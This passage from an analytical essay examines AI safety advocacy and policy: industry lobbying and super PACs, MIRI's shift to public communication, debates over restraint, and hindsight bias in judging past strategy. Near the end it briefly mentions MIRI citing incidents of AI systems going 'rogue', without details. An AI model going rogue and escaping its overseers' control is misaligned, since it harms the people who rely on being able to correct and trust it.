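The order of events fits either explanation, because ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came within about six months. The later figures favour the explanation that commercial interests drove the lobbying. Public Citizen's count of AI lobbyists grew by 878 in 2023 and by another 1,360 over the next two years, after Washington's interest in safety rules had faded. The number of lobbyists working on data centres rose from 68 in 2022 to more than 400 in 2025, and their requests for power lines were unrelated to warnings about extinction.

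Public Citizen attributed the 2023 jump in AI lobbying to the spread of AI products and Biden's executive order. If RAND shaped the order, safety advocates indirectly brought in some lobbyists. But Biden signed the order on 30 October, too late to explain most of that year's growth.

Leading the Future's own explanation is the best evidence that the 2023 advocacy provoked organized opposition. Its two leaders told the Wall Street Journal that there was "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" and that their network would be the "counterforce", according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. However, people raising $100 million have a reason to exaggerate their opponents' strength. The leaders also complained in the same statement of "a patchwork of regulation", so differing state laws may also have motivated them.

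Andreessen gave another account of his motives in a December 2024 interview. He said Biden officials had told him that spring that the government would let only a few big companies develop advanced AI, and that this helped persuade him to support Trump. If he was right about what they said, he was reacting to a threat to his investments. The safety community had helped get the government to consider limits on advanced AI, but he would presumably have been just as angry if the idea had come from the Pentagon.

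Leading the Future's first target was Bores, a legislator whose bill had passed, rather than a prominent campaigner or a signatory of the pause letter. This also suggests that laws triggered the opposition. Safety advocates helped draw the attack by supporting the bill, but the group might also have attacked a legislator who wrote an expensive law on copyright or data centres.

Crypto companies are a useful comparison because they organized politically even though nobody was warning that their products might cause human extinction. They responded to hostile financial regulators and sceptical senators with Fairshake, a super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections and took credit when Sherrod Brown, one of those senators, lost his seat. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's method and hired some of the same people. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, is also a Fairshake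 spokesman, and a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future sends candidates a questionnaire much like the one the crypto campaign used to grade them. Andreessen Horowitz backed both efforts.

A rich industry can build an election fund without a safety movement provoking it, though it does seem to need a threat of regulation, which crypto also faced. The crypto precedent also explains some of the timing better than the pause letter does. Investors saw Fairshake apparently succeed in November 2024, state AI bills multiplied, Congress refused to override them, and the AI fund appeared the following August.

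A large response is unsurprising given the money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center. A rule that cut their combined value by 1% would cost their owners about $20 billion, roughly 250 times what all AI super PACs spent on the elections. Companies also keep spending when public opinion turns against them. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Some of that money pays for lobbying in favour of oversight, because the three companies disagree about regulation.

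The money at stake probably explains most of the opposition's size. Safety advocacy had more influence on whom the opponents attacked and what they said. Advocates helped produce the bills that companies fought, and their connections to one rich donor and one AI company made it easy for Republicans to accuse them of hidden influence. Critics of the 2023 surge can fairly blame it for some of this, though many of the accusations concerned fellowships and grants that began before 2023.

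### Less money, or money sooner

If the size of the industry explains the opposition, advocates would have met less of it before 2022. About 1,300 people lobbied on AI in each of those years, many on subjects such as self-driving cars. OpenAI was a small nonprofit until 2019, and Google and Microsoft, though already rich, earned little from the kind of model that worried the safety community. One participant in the forum discussion of Politico's article proposed, as a rough rule, that lobbying against regulation grows with the share of the world's private wealth that strict regulation would destroy. By that rule, opposition would never be weaker than it was in 2018.

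If advocacy provokes opposition, an early campaign would have drawn in lobbyists sooner. The European evidence is the best test of this, and it supports the idea more than the American figures do. Google and Microsoft fought the rules on general-purpose AI in 2022, within months of the French proposal and before ChatGPT's release. Advocates in Washington in 2018 would have faced similar lobbyists with far fewer people of their own than they have now, and without a friendly super PAC or public anger about data centres.

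The two explanations can be combined, because a company has reason to spend more against a rule that would cost it more and is more likely to pass. Early advocates could therefore have expected little resistance to a measure that cost companies little, much as SB 53 met less resistance than SB 1047. But a licence would have drawn opposition from the biggest companies once it had a serious chance of passing. Those companies had much less to lose in 2018 than they do now, but they could easily have outspent a community that spent about $10 million a year in total.

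An early law would also have had to survive the industry's later spending against AI regulation. Trump revoked Biden's executive order within a day of taking office, but the attempt to suspend state AI laws failed in the Senate by 99 votes to 1, even though the industry had made it a priority. A modest state law passed in 2018 might therefore still be in force.

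## MIRI's turn to public communication and other changes of mind

Few of the people who kept quiet about AI risk before 2023 have since said this was a mistake. More say that ChatGPT changed what was possible, or regret something narrower, such as how timidly they spoke afterwards.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) changed the most. It had worked mainly on technical questions for about twenty years, and in 2016 it advised the White House against broad regulation. It now tries to persuade governments to halt development of the most advanced AI worldwide.

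### Two reasons for a new strategy

In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. He gave two main reasons.

One reason for MIRI's turn to public communication was pessimism about the research. MIRI had started an ambitious technical programme in 2017, and in December 2020 Nate Soares, now its president, wrote that it had "largely failed". By 2023 MIRI thought it very unlikely that anyone would learn to control superintelligence in time. In a poll of most of its researchers that autumn, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

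The other reason was the change in public discussion after ChatGPT. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and his article was the most-read page on Time's website for a week. At a Senate forum later that year, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. Bourgon wrote that at the start of 2023 MIRI would not have predicted this much interest.

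This second reason doesn't imply that the earlier course was wrong, because lawmakers might have ignored the same warning in 2018. But Bourgon also admitted that the public and officials had been more receptive than MIRI expected, and MIRI formed some of those expectations after ChatGPT's release. Since MIRI misjudged its audience in early 2023, it may have misjudged it earlier too.

The first reason is more awkward for MIRI because it doesn't depend on ChatGPT. MIRI began to scale back its research in late 2020 but turned to communications only in 2023. In between, it looked for better plans, supported smaller research projects and debated with others working on AI risk. A public campaign in 2021 would therefore have displaced little research that MIRI still believed in.

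Bourgon explained that the obstacles to an international ban had seemed obvious, so until recently MIRI had put much more hope in a technical solution, even though no one had made much progress on one. This reasoning is close to the double standard Grace complained about in December 2022.

Some people thought MIRI's new strategy was a mistake. One person at MIRI argued in a written dissent that research was still what the organization did best, and that it would achieve more by persuading companies and scientific advisers than by seeking regulation in the next one to three years. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and mainly discourage people from doing technical work.

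### Blunt speech and a bestseller

MIRI published its communications strategy in May 2024. It wanted to reach policymakers and their staff, advisers with national security experience, and the general public, because elected officials want the public's approval. As an interim measure until governments agreed to a shutdown, MIRI asked them and the AI companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical arrangements for stopping dangerous projects quickly.

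Several people had advised MIRI's communications manager to stay well within the Overton window and save up credibility. MIRI declined, partly because plenty of other groups were already doing that. It wrote that many staff at those groups privately agreed with MIRI but published a "watered-down version". It also thought that nobody would take a step as drastic as a worldwide shutdown without hearing the whole argument. It accepted that some people might stop inviting it to meetings.

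MIRI's approach works better when groups divide the labour than as advice for everyone. MIRI could risk losing invitations partly because more diplomatic groups were still receiving them.

MIRI still worried about its reputation. Its strategy ruled out organizing protests, and its staff checked their public writing so carefully that little of it appeared at first. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a new writer apologizes for how little the team had published in six months and explains, "Respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not."

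The strategy's main product was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. It became a New York Times bestseller, according to MIRI (2025). By June 2026 it was on sale in seven other languages. In its December newsletter, MIRI (2025) also reported that its researchers had drafted an international agreement to halt superintelligence development, that its staff were spending more time with policymakers in Washington, and that Bourgon had testified to the Canadian House of Commons.

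Donors responded too. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose money, given through Open Philanthropy, had paid for much of the community's quiet engagement. The two gifts total more than seven times the combined 2014 spending of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

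The closest thing to a political result is a bill in the US Senate. Soares and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026, according to Transformer, and by September Sanders had proposed a law against AI systems that exceed human abilities, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The meeting may have helped, but Sanders has criticized billionaires for decades and needed little persuading to restrict their companies. So far none of this work has produced a law or a treaty.

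### Soares on courage

Three months before the book came out, Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, accused many people in AI safety of cowardice, especially those working on policy in Washington. By courage he meant naming the problem you believe in, however politely. Someone who is terrified of superintelligence but talks only about terrorists making bioweapons is not being courageous in this sense.

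He described a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that their own worries were much bigger and included superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

Soares's main evidence was the praise his book had received before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they didn't have time. Most people they knew only through distant connections, such as Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, also endorsed it. But few celebrities answered their cold emails, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none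 had yet been willing to do so in public.

Five out of seven is a good result, but seven is a small sample. Even if Soares had picked the seven at random, the true share of such people who would praise the book could be anywhere from about 30% to 96%. Endorsing a book also doesn't commit anyone to a policy, and the members of Congress, whose votes a law would need, were the ones who kept their praise private.

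The essay also recounts a disagreement over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters, some of them friends, to say outright that AI could cause extinction and to demand stricter rules. After the veto, one drafter concluded that this advice was "dead wrong" and that a slightly weaker bill might have passed.

Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He quoted Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who described regulation as a gift to China or big technology companies, and inferred that politicians hadn't understood what the bill was for. He asked why its supporters were requesting annual reports if they really thought everyone might die. He admitted that each of them had taken the bill's failure as support for what they already believed. Both theories had predicted trouble for the bill, so the veto gave little reason to prefer one over the other.

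Three months after the essay, Newsom signed SB 53, which left out the parts of SB 1047 that companies disliked most. This supports the drafter's view that a weaker bill could pass in California. Soares could still answer that such a mild law won't prevent extinction, and MIRI predicts in its own strategy that ordinary politics will weaken safety laws into ineffective compromises.

The drafter did change their mind a little, telling Soares that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window. But they still weren't sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder because, as Soares reported in a footnote, seeing courage work in 2025 doesn't necessarily mean it would have worked in 2023. What worked in 2025 is an even weaker guide to what would have worked in 2018.

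Another participant in the discussion of the essay objected that ChatGPT had changed people's minds by showing what AI could do, so the change was little evidence of what a few brave speakers can achieve. The 2023 polls partly support this, since Americans were already more worried in January, before either open letter. But the polls don't show what influenced officials, and Soares's argument is mostly about officials.

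*tlevin's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, had defended the opposite approach in 2024. It argued that the most effective people in Washington look for small wins that are useful in themselves and make the next demand seem smaller, and that radical proposals can make the proposer's allies look unreasonable too. SB 53 is a fair example of a small win, but tlevin admitted knowing of little systematic evidence for either approach.

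### "Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy"

The most open argument about what the community should have said before ChatGPT took place in late 2023. Staff at the AI company Conjecture had accused many people in AI safety of lying about how worried they were. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, published afterwards, is a conversation about the accusation between habryka, who helped run the forum LessWrong, and OliviaJ, who had moved to Washington after about six months at Conjecture.

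In habryka's account, people in AI governance had argued the loudest for restraint over the previous five years or so, urging others to talk less about extinction in public, avoid the media and leave powerful people alone, for fear of looking like clowns. After FTX collapsed, many people lost patience with this advice and began to speak publicly, and habryka thought the resulting letters and articles were what had moved policy.

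habryka guessed that they could have done this at least a year earlier. There was even "a decent chance" they could have shifted the Overton window in 2015, when Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind were taking an interest. But habryka also offered a rival story, in which anyone who raised the subject before ChatGPT "would have been laughed out of the room".

OliviaJ doubted that people could have spoken loudly before ChatGPT without the backlash they feared. OliviaJ had heard secondhand that one congressional office took a visitor less seriously after the visitor mentioned extinction. Even so, OliviaJ thought governance people often overestimated the downsides of honesty. Both welcomed Politico's articles about the community's influence in Washington, and OliviaJ's impression was that exposure had so far hindered the work very little.

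The interest in 2015 is weaker evidence than habryka suggests. It came mainly from people who ran or funded technology companies, while officials who considered the subject over the next few years mostly set it aside.

The accusers had also practised restraint. Months before making these accusations, according to habryka, someone from Conjecture had pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI because they might harm relations with the company. OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different version.

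A researcher at OpenAI commented underneath that people take the dangers of AI seriously roughly in proportion to how seriously they take AGI, so governments' new interest in regulation "wasn't feasible until after ChatGPT". That supports the earlier restraint, but the researcher also criticized both camps, saying that people in Washington had been too slow to speak up once ChatGPT was out, and that those most convinced of doom had been far too pessimistic about governance and should draw a bigger lesson from having been wrong.

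One of the pessimists replied that between about 2018 and 2021 they had known of no policy that seemed likely to help, and had disliked watching effective altruists seek positions of power without knowing what to do with them. They still basically stood by that objection, but said they had been wrong about the public. They had accepted the idea that most people would see any advance in AI as business as usual, and then ChatGPT alarmed many people. They also resolved to put less trust in Yudkowsky's rhetoric about how the world works when he hadn't explained his reasoning.

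The reply separates pessimism about policy from pessimism about the public. Nobody has shown that the pessimist overlooked a good policy in 2019. But the forecast about the public was wrong, and people who relied on it had less reason to prepare for a moment like 2023.

### Green-Lowe and the Center for AI Policy

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, one of the few groups in Washington that lobbied Congress about AI safety. The center failed to find enough funding and closed in 2025. That year he published seven posts arguing that the field should shift money and people from research to advocacy.

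Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in American AI governance. The head of the French think tank CeSIA quotes the resulting ratio of 3.6 to one. About 73 researchers would have to become advocates to make the numbers equal without hiring anyone.

Green-Lowe thought academic research influenced lawmakers too indirectly. A paper on the merits of different kinds of policy might help a specialist criticize a particular proposal. The criticism might help someone draft a better version, which might then be easier to promote on Capitol Hill. He thought a field with thousands of advocates had room for a few academics whose influence was so diluted, but his own field had fewer than 60 advocates.

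He needed donations for an advocacy group when he made this argument, and the count is his own estimate. But he was writing in 2025, when Congress and the states had plenty of bills to argue about. In 2018, the researchers he would have turned into advocates couldn't agree on what to ask for, so a reader can accept his advice for 2025 without thinking it would have been right seven years earlier.

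The head of CeSIA admired the Center for AI Policy and didn't know why funders had turned it down, though he acknowledged they may have had good reasons. He suspected that a new research organization was easier to fund than a new advocacy group. If he is right, funders still preferred research after the years of restraint that had justified the preference were over. One closure is weak evidence for that, and Moskovitz's gift to MIRI soon afterwards shows that an outspoken group could raise a lot of money.

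### Reassessments in 2026

More people looked back on past restraint on AI policy in 2026, as AI became a major political issue. Their views can be grouped by whether they concern the years before or after ChatGPT's release, and much of the regret concerns the later years. Some people appear in both groups because they judge the two periods differently.

| Verdict on restraint | Before ChatGPT | From 2023 on |
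|---|---|---|
| Regret it | habryka, tentatively; Alfour | Soares; Green-Lowe; the OpenAI researcher; the head of CeSIA |
| Defend it | OliviaJ, tentatively; the former pessimist, in part; the head of CeSIA | tlevin |
| Say conditions changed | MIRI; the OpenAI researcher | Leong (2026), in *What should the EA community be doing now* |

The head of CeSIA appears in two rows because he regrets his own recent vagueness about extinction but judges people who made a similar choice earlier less harshly. In 2022 a forum post proposed that more people leave technical research and try to slow AI down. Critics replied that this outreach would be clumsy and would therefore backfire. He now calls their reply "probably reasonable on the evidence of the time".

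In July 2026, Chris Leong wrote that a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had opened the Overton window wide again. He warned that the opening after ChatGPT hadn't lasted and advised using the new one. He did not say whether anyone could have opened it sooner.

Transformer criticizes the community for working in private but concedes that its fear of publicity "wasn't paranoid". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* warned a wide audience about dangerous AI in 2014 and partly inspired the founding of OpenAI, one of the companies now building it. That is probably the best example of publicity backfiring. It is weak evidence against lobbying, however, because the readers who founded OpenAI were rich technologists, and legislators could not have started a rival laboratory after reading the book.

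MIRI comes close to expressing regret when it says on its website that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency", but it doesn't say that it should have campaigned earlier. In autumn 2026 MIRI announced that the global conversation on AI had begun, and linked this to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, calls for a slowdown from AI companies' chief executives and staff, and several incidents in which AI systems had gone rogue.

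Most of those warnings came from inside the companies. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that Coxon's message was an old one, but it spread much further than earlier versions. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the American government to support a way to "deliberately pace" development. Critics often blame the community's silence on friendships with people at these companies, but the same ties may have helped put worried people in positions where the public would eventually listen to them.

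One researcher estimated in early 2026 that Anthropic employed more than half of the AI safety field's talent, weighted by skill, and lamented that the community no longer really existed outside the company. Another member of the community called that an exaggeration, because many AI safety organizations are not part of Anthropic.

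## Judging the strategy by what could have been known

Everyone now arguing about the AI safety community's restraint knows that ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and that ministers were soon asking for advice. People who chose careers or made grants in 2016 and 2020 knew neither. Psychologists have found that such knowledge is hard to set aside, and it can mislead both those who regret the restraint and those who defend it.

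### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once you know it happened. The classic evidence comes from Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Fischhoff gave students at Israeli universities a short description of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the description. Others also read a final sentence presenting one of four possible outcomes as the true one. The outcome varied by group, so most of these students read a false one. All the students then estimated from the description how likely each outcome had been.

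Students who didn't know how the war ended put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who believed the British had won put it at 57%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like this one, and in every case students who thought the reported outcome had happened rated it as more likely. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. Students who believed the British had won also thought it very relevant that British officers had learned caution after early defeats, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it much less so.

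When Fischhoff told one group of students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, the average rise was still 9.2 points. In a related study, people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. So someone who remembers always knowing that AI would become a political issue may be sincere but wrong.

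Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists a successful replication from 2021, with 890 participants, and two failures from 2024 and 2025. But researchers have also found the bias in other settings, and one experiment tested a question very close to whether the community should have prepared for a policy window.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked 76 Stanford students about a city with a new drawbridge. Debris might get stuck under the bridge in winter and cause a flood. An operator could prevent this by raising the bridge, but paying someone to stand by all winter was expensive. One group of students decided in advance whether to hire the operator. A second group learned that the city hadn't hired one and that a flood had followed, and decided whether the city had been negligent. Temple Law's *When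 a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that 24% of the first group wanted the operator, while 57% of the second thought the city should have hired one. Some students in the second group also heard a judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to consider other ways things might have turned out, but the warning made no significant difference.

### Grading a decision by its outcome

People make a related mistake even when they know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both cases.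 Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect, even among participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be fair evidence of a decision's quality when nobody knows what the decision maker knew. If a bridge collapses and the engineer's notes are missing, it's reasonable to suspect the engineer. The same is partly true of the AI safety community, because much of its reasoning happened in private conversations. But forecasts, technical papers and recollections survive, and they show roughly what people could have known at different times.

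### What people could have known in 2016

Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the survey that the White House quoted that year. The experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after machines could do most human jobs about as well as a typical person.

A larger survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), covered 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016. Taken together, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, and a 10% chance within nine years. Some were asked instead when all occupations would be automated, which is logically almost the same question, and they put the 50% date 122 years away. Such a large gap suggests many of the researchers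 had no settled opinion.

Their forecasts for particular tasks would have been more useful to someone planning for public attention. The researchers expected AI to beat people at writing high-school essays by 2026, an ability that was bound to interest parents and teachers, and eventually politicians. But they also expected AI to beat people at translation by 2024, and machine translation improved enormously over those years without leading to a summit. It was hard to guess which achievement would alarm people, and Grace and colleagues didn't ask when voters or ministers would start to care. They also published their results only in May 2017, so few people could have used them in 2016.

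Some people in the community had another reason not to prepare. A participant in the 2023 forum discussion *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* recalled that in the early 2000s most people thought insight mattered far more than resources, and imagined a bright programmer building AGI in a basement. Another participant thought this idea had survived until a few years before ChatGPT. Anyone who believed it had little reason to build relationships with congressional staff, because a law was unlikely to stop such a programmer in time.

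### What people could have known in 2020

The technical evidence had changed a great deal by the end of 2020. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but at first held back the full version for fear of misuse. In January 2020 its researchers published a paper on scaling laws, reporting that a language model's errors in predicting text fell smoothly as developers added computing power, training text and parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, followed that June.

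One participant in the forum discussion had mostly ignored this type of model until GPT-3 came out. GPT-3 could learn a pattern from a single example and write fairly competent code, and many people had thought both were a long way off. Another participant remembered that GPT-3 surprised most people, but that the Covid pandemic was distracting them.

The scaling laws also weakened the basement theory. If better models needed far more computing power, the most capable ones would probably come from a few rich organizations, which a government could find and regulate. This made preparing for legislation seem more worthwhile than it had in 2010. Still, nobody could tell from the scaling curves which abilities a larger model would have, let alone when the public would notice them.

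Expert surveys were little help, because the latest published results in the line of surveys begun by Grace and her colleagues were still from 2016. A 2019 follow-up included 49 people whose answers could be matched with their earlier ones, but *Forecasting AI Progress* did not report the results until June 2022. Muehlhauser's 2021 guess about when the decisive period would begin spanned 35 years, which was wide enough to support almost any plan.

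A few people expected more public attention. The former FHI researcher who wanted to repair relations with AI ethics researchers recalled thinking, around 2019, that the quarrel could well get much worse once worries about AI went mainstream. Someone who later joined an AI company had also expected the subject to go mainstream and the quality of the debate to fall as a result. This person had expected a gradual change, with the community asking for a little more as each new group was persuaded, and was surprised by how suddenly it happened. Both were writing in 2023, so hindsight may have distorted their memories, as it did people's memories of their predictions about Nixon's trips.

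### What people could have known in mid-2022

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, came closest to predicting what happened. In the forum discussion, he wrote that in 2022 it "was becoming clear that there'd be a huge flood of interest." One reason was that he expected AI models to pass a certain score on MMLU, a test of exam questions from many subjects, probably in 2023, and thought Google would then start to see AI as a threat to the survival of its search engine. The other was that he had been to a rich person's party where well-connected guests were becoming much more anxious about AI.

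Hendrycks therefore did much less technical work that year and spent the time on outreach. A fuller copy of the discussion, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, lists his projects:

- A competition for short arguments about AI risk.
- A paper explaining to a general audience how natural selection might favour AIs over humans. He finished it early and held it back for months so that it would come out around the release of GPT-4.
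- A paper for machine-learning researchers on analysing how their work affects extinction risk, which he later thought had appeared about a year too soon.
- An overview of catastrophic risks from AI, begun the following winter.
- A textbook on AI safety, ethics and society.

Hendrycks also recalled his forecast after the event, but he had acted on it. Another participant remembered entering the competition in mid-2022, and someone who helped run it said nearly all the entries were poor. Hendrycks's preparation also shows how little time there was. He had only a draft of the overview in April 2023, after the pause letter had come out, and none of the projects on his list was a draft law.

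Other signs were public too. In June 2022, newspapers around the world covered a Google engineer's claim that the chatbot LaMDA was sentient, so chatbots could evidently attract press attention.

Most researchers did not foresee a sudden change in the technology. In August 2022, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported the first results of a new survey, which gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2059. The 2016 survey had put that date at 2061. A third survey, conducted after ChatGPT's release, put it at 2047, which *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes as a thirteen-year shift in a single survey round. The specialists changed their forecast far more in the year after ChatGPT than in the six years before it, so it would be harsh to blame grantmakers for not having been more certain.

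However, the 2022 survey contained two findings that advocates could have used to brief lawmakers three months before ChatGPT's release. The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority had risen from 49% in 2016 to 69%, and 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome.

### When staying ready pays

Whether the community should have prepared depends on the yearly cost of staying ready (*c*), the chance that a policy window opens in a given year (*h*), and the value of being ready when it does (*V*). Staying ready pays when *hV* is greater than *c*. Kamin and Rachlinski used a similar rule from American negligence law, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the possible loss multiplied by the chance of an accident.

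In an example with invented numbers, a small team with draft bills, trained spokespeople and contacts in government costs $1 million a year. When a window opens, the community would give up $10 million of its other work to have the team in place. The team is then worth keeping if the chance of a window is above 10% a year.

| Yearly chance of a window (*h*) | Expected yearly benefit (*hV*) | Yearly cost (*c*) | Verdict |
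|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.2 million | $1 million | Not worth it |
| 20% | $2 million | $1 million | Worth it |
| Nearly 100%, as it seems in hindsight | Nearly $10 million | $1 million | Obviously worth it |

Two sensible people could therefore have disagreed in 2018 just because one thought a window unlikely and the other didn't. Once a window has opened, people may be tempted to use the bottom row, but a milder bias can also change the verdict. In Fischhoff's experiments, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, on average. Doubling the odds turns a 2% chance into about 4%, which is still too low to change the verdict, but turns 6% into about 11%, which is just high enough.

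Hindsight also makes preparation look cheaper. A team hired at the start of 2015 would have cost $8 million by the end of 2022, leaving a gain of $2 million, while one hired at the start of 2022 would have cost $1 million and left a gain of $9 million. But nobody in 2015 could have known that 2022 was the better year to start.

The 2016 survey gives a rough idea of what *h* might have been. A 10% chance of machines outperforming people at everything within nine years works out at about 1.2% a year, and politicians would surely have noticed by then. An even chance of AI writing better school essays within ten years is about 7% a year, if such a machine was enough to open a window. Both figures are below the 10% threshold. After GPT-3, and certainly by mid-2022, an estimate of 20% would have been defensible, though still a guess.

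High stakes alone don't justify raising *V*, the value of being ready, above $10 million, though someone who fears extinction might find that figure absurdly low. The community's other work was also supposed to prevent extinction, so higher stakes make that work more valuable too. *V* should rise only if readiness would have reduced the risk more than the research it displaced, and the real disagreement was over whether it would have. If *V* were $100 million, a 2% chance would be enough.

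If the objection that plans become outdated is right, *c* is higher. Suppose the team had to spend an extra $3 million every two years rewriting its bills for new kinds of AI. The yearly cost would rise to $2.5 million and the threshold to 25%, so the team would no longer be worth keeping even at 20%.

Cheaper preparation is much easier to justify. Suppose one person working part-time could keep a list of possible requests, trained speakers and useful officials for $50,000 a year, and that the list would be worth $5 million when a window opened. It would be worth funding if the chance of a window opening were above 1% a year, so even someone who thought that very unlikely should have wanted it. These numbers are also invented, but at a 2% chance, the list would only need to be worth more than $2.5 million to justify its cost.

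### Applying the same test to the defenders

People who defend restraint also know how 2023 turned out. One of them credited that year's successes to twenty years of groundwork, which judges the strategy by its outcome. Even if ChatGPT had played no part, a good result in 2023 wouldn't show that restraint was the best choice in 2018.

Early restraint looks better partly because of luck, since the policy window opened after the field had grown. If a serious AI accident in 2019 had started a sudden debate in Congress, the community would have had few people to send and hardly any proposals. Its restraint would now look negligent, even though its leaders would have made the same decisions with the same information.

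Defenders also use hindsight when they dismiss early plans because the demands of 2023 soon became unworkable. People in 2018 could have expected AI to change quickly, but they couldn't have known which proposals would fail. Flynn's case for waiting doesn't rely on hindsight, because he wrote it down in 2017. But it depended on research to work out what to ask for, so anyone who wanted to keep waiting after Muehlhauser's discouraging 2021 report needed a new reason.

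The prediction that a campaign would backfire deserves the same scrutiny. Nobody ran that campaign, so the prediction was never tested. Defenders of restraint who cite the lack of a backlash before 2023 as proof that restraint prevented one are assuming what they need to show.

### Which mistakes people could have seen at the time

Failing to analyse the option of slowing AI down was a mistake by the standards of the time. Grace complained about it in December 2022, but her complaint didn't depend on ChatGPT. A few people could have spent a few months on the question in 2016, even if they had then decided against a campaign.

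Failing to make preparations that would have taken little effort was a mistake for the same reason. People could have planned for a sudden political shift without knowing when it would come, and the idea that one might come was not new, since Kingdon had described policy windows more than thirty years before 2016. Yet one participant in the forum discussion said the community had never discussed the possibility of such a sudden shift in the Overton window. Another quoted a friend, a good forecaster, who complained that people in these circles "don't actually do scenario analysis."

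One participant accused Ras1513 of "massive hindsight bias" and replied that the community might have prepared for any of many possible futures by mistake. Ras1513 agreed about the bias and later labelled the post to say so. But people trained to speak to journalists would have been useful in most of those futures.

In the comments on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI safety research, one reader doubted that a disappointing result counts as a mistake if no feasible alternative would have done much better. That is a good defense of decisions made in 2016, when few people worked in the field, but a weaker one for decisions made after 2018, when FHI had money to spare.

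However, nobody could reasonably have been expected to foresee the timing or strength of ChatGPT's effect. For years voters had cared far more about the economy and health care than about AGI, and one participant saw no sign beforehand that this would change so abruptly. Even a perfect forecast of the technology wouldn't have been enough, because OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model much like ones that developers could already use. The sudden change in November 2022 was mostly in how many people tried such a model.
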